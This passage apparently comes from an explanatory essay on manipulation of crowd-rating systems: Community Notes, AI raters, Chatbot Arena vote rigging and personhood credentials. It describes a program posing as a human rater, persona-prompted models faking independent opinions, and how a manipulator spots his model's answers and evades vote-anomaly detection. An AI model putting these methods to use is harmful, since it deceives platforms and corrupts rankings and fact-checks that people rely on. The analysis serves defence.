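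The Community Writer also withdraws its own notes if early ratings, sometimes only three, suggest they will fail. This saves raters' time, but it could make good AI notes easier to suppress than human ones, because a few hostile early raters might be enough to get a note withdrawn.

### AI raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues that AI should write notes but people alone should decide which ones appear, because public trust in the system comes from their judgement. X follows this rule and offers no official way for a program to submit ratings, but a program could still operate an account that supposedly belongs to a human contributor.

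Such raters might be quite accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues mention an experiment in which simulated crowds of AI agents judged the truth of claims better than human crowds did. But the bridging algorithm also needs raters' judgments to be independent. If someone gives one language model a left-wing persona and a right-wing persona, and both approve a note, the algorithm will treat them as opponents who agree. They may agree because they share a model and its mistakes. Counting them as two independent opinions would build correlation neglect into the formula.

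### A leaderboard where every vote counts equally

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard of AI models that has no bridging rule. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. High scores bring publicity, so developers have a reason to cheat.

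If a model has won half of 10,000 votes against equal opponents, 300 more votes, all in its favour, raise its score by about 10 points on a chess-style rating scale. That is enough to overtake any rival less than 10 points ahead. Because the site hides the models' names, the manipulator must first work out which answers come from his model. He can learn to recognise its style or ask a question that it answers in a distinctive way.

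*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of votes could raise a model's rank, while *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that changing the rankings would take roughly a thousand. Both used simulations rather than the live leaderboard, which already had some protection, including bot detection.

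Requiring people to log in makes votes more expensive only if the site also limits how many each account can cast. With a limit of ten, a thousand votes take 100 accounts, which cost $300 at $3 each, the price of a phone number for Community Notes. A stricter limit costs the manipulator more but also blocks more honest votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* suggests that a site could set the limit at the number of votes the median user casts, but half of its users would then be at or above the limit.

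A site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. *Improving Your Model Ranking* shows that this defence can be weak. When the simulated manipulator voted normally about a fifth of the time, the detector caught only 20% of the fakes, and he lost less than 15% of his gain. Filtering out individual suspicious votes reduced the gain further, but his model still rose by more than six places.

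Arena has the simpler rule, but moving its rankings takes far more votes than the ten or so that can change whether a note is shown. This is because a model's score is based on thousands of votes, while most notes get only a few dozen. Bridging makes each fake vote harder to use, but it doesn't make up for having so few real ones. Bridging would also be difficult to copy on Arena, where many visitors vote too rarely to reveal a viewpoint and no single disagreement divides them.

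### Proving that an account belongs to a person

All these defences work better if nobody can open a hundred accounts. A site could ask for everyone's passport, but many people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as criticising their employer or government. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a way to check that each account belongs to a different real person without learning who that person is. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

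The credential system involves an issuer, a user and a website. The issuer, such as a government office, checks once that the user is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then puts one on her phone. When she joins a website, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also produces a code that is always the same for her on that site but different on every other site. If she tries to open a second account, the site detects the repeated code and refuses. Sites can't compare codes to find out whether they share a user.

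The best-known system of this kind in use is World ID, which gives a credential to people who let a device scan their irises. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes the iris pattern as a marker that can show each person is unique. Most sites still use weaker checks, such as the phone number Community Notes asks for, or checks that reveal more about the user, such as the identity documents CloudResearch asks for.

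A credential shows that an account belongs to a real person, but not that she is honest, just as a "verified purchase" label doesn't show that a review is sincere. She may let an AI agent use the account, or rent it to someone else. Many people would probably rent theirs out, since thousands of Amazon customers wrote fake reviews in exchange for a free product, and people already trade survey accounts on Facebook. If a credential rents for $10, ten fake raters cost $100 instead of $30. If X also asked only 1% of contributors about each note, the manipulator would need to rent a thousand credentials for $10,000, and any of the thousand owners could tell a reporter.

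Thieves could also take over credentials by stealing phones. An issuer can cancel a stolen credential and issue a new one, but if replacement is easy, people can get a second credential by claiming to have lost the first.

Credentials would not stop real people from coordinating. The Telegram subscribers who may have hidden the note about Jacqueline Kennedy could all have passed the check, as could the Indian party volunteers who posted the same slogans at an agreed time. A bridging rule or a random sample is more useful against such groups.

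Any identity check also excludes some people, including those without documents or a suitable phone and those who distrust the issuer. On most sites, this loses some honest votes. The harm could be greater in Community Notes, because a note needs support from both sides. If many people on one side refuse to sign up, good notes may fail without their ratings, and the few from that side who do sign up gain more power to block notes.

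The mathematics hides a user's identity from websites but not from the issuer, who has to examine her documents or body. If her iris scan leaks, she can't change her irises the way she could change a password. Privacy concerns led Spain and Hong Kong to order World to stop scanning people in 2024. Issuers can limit the danger by deleting the scans, but they still need to keep a code derived from them to compare with new applicants.

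A single issuer whose credential most large sites required could also shut a person out of public discussion by refusing or cancelling hers, and a government might order it to do that to critics. Having several independent issuers reduces this risk, but it lets one person collect a credential from each. With five issuers, a swarm of 10,000 accounts would still need at least 2,000 people, but two people could supply all the ratings for a note that needs only ten to be displayed.
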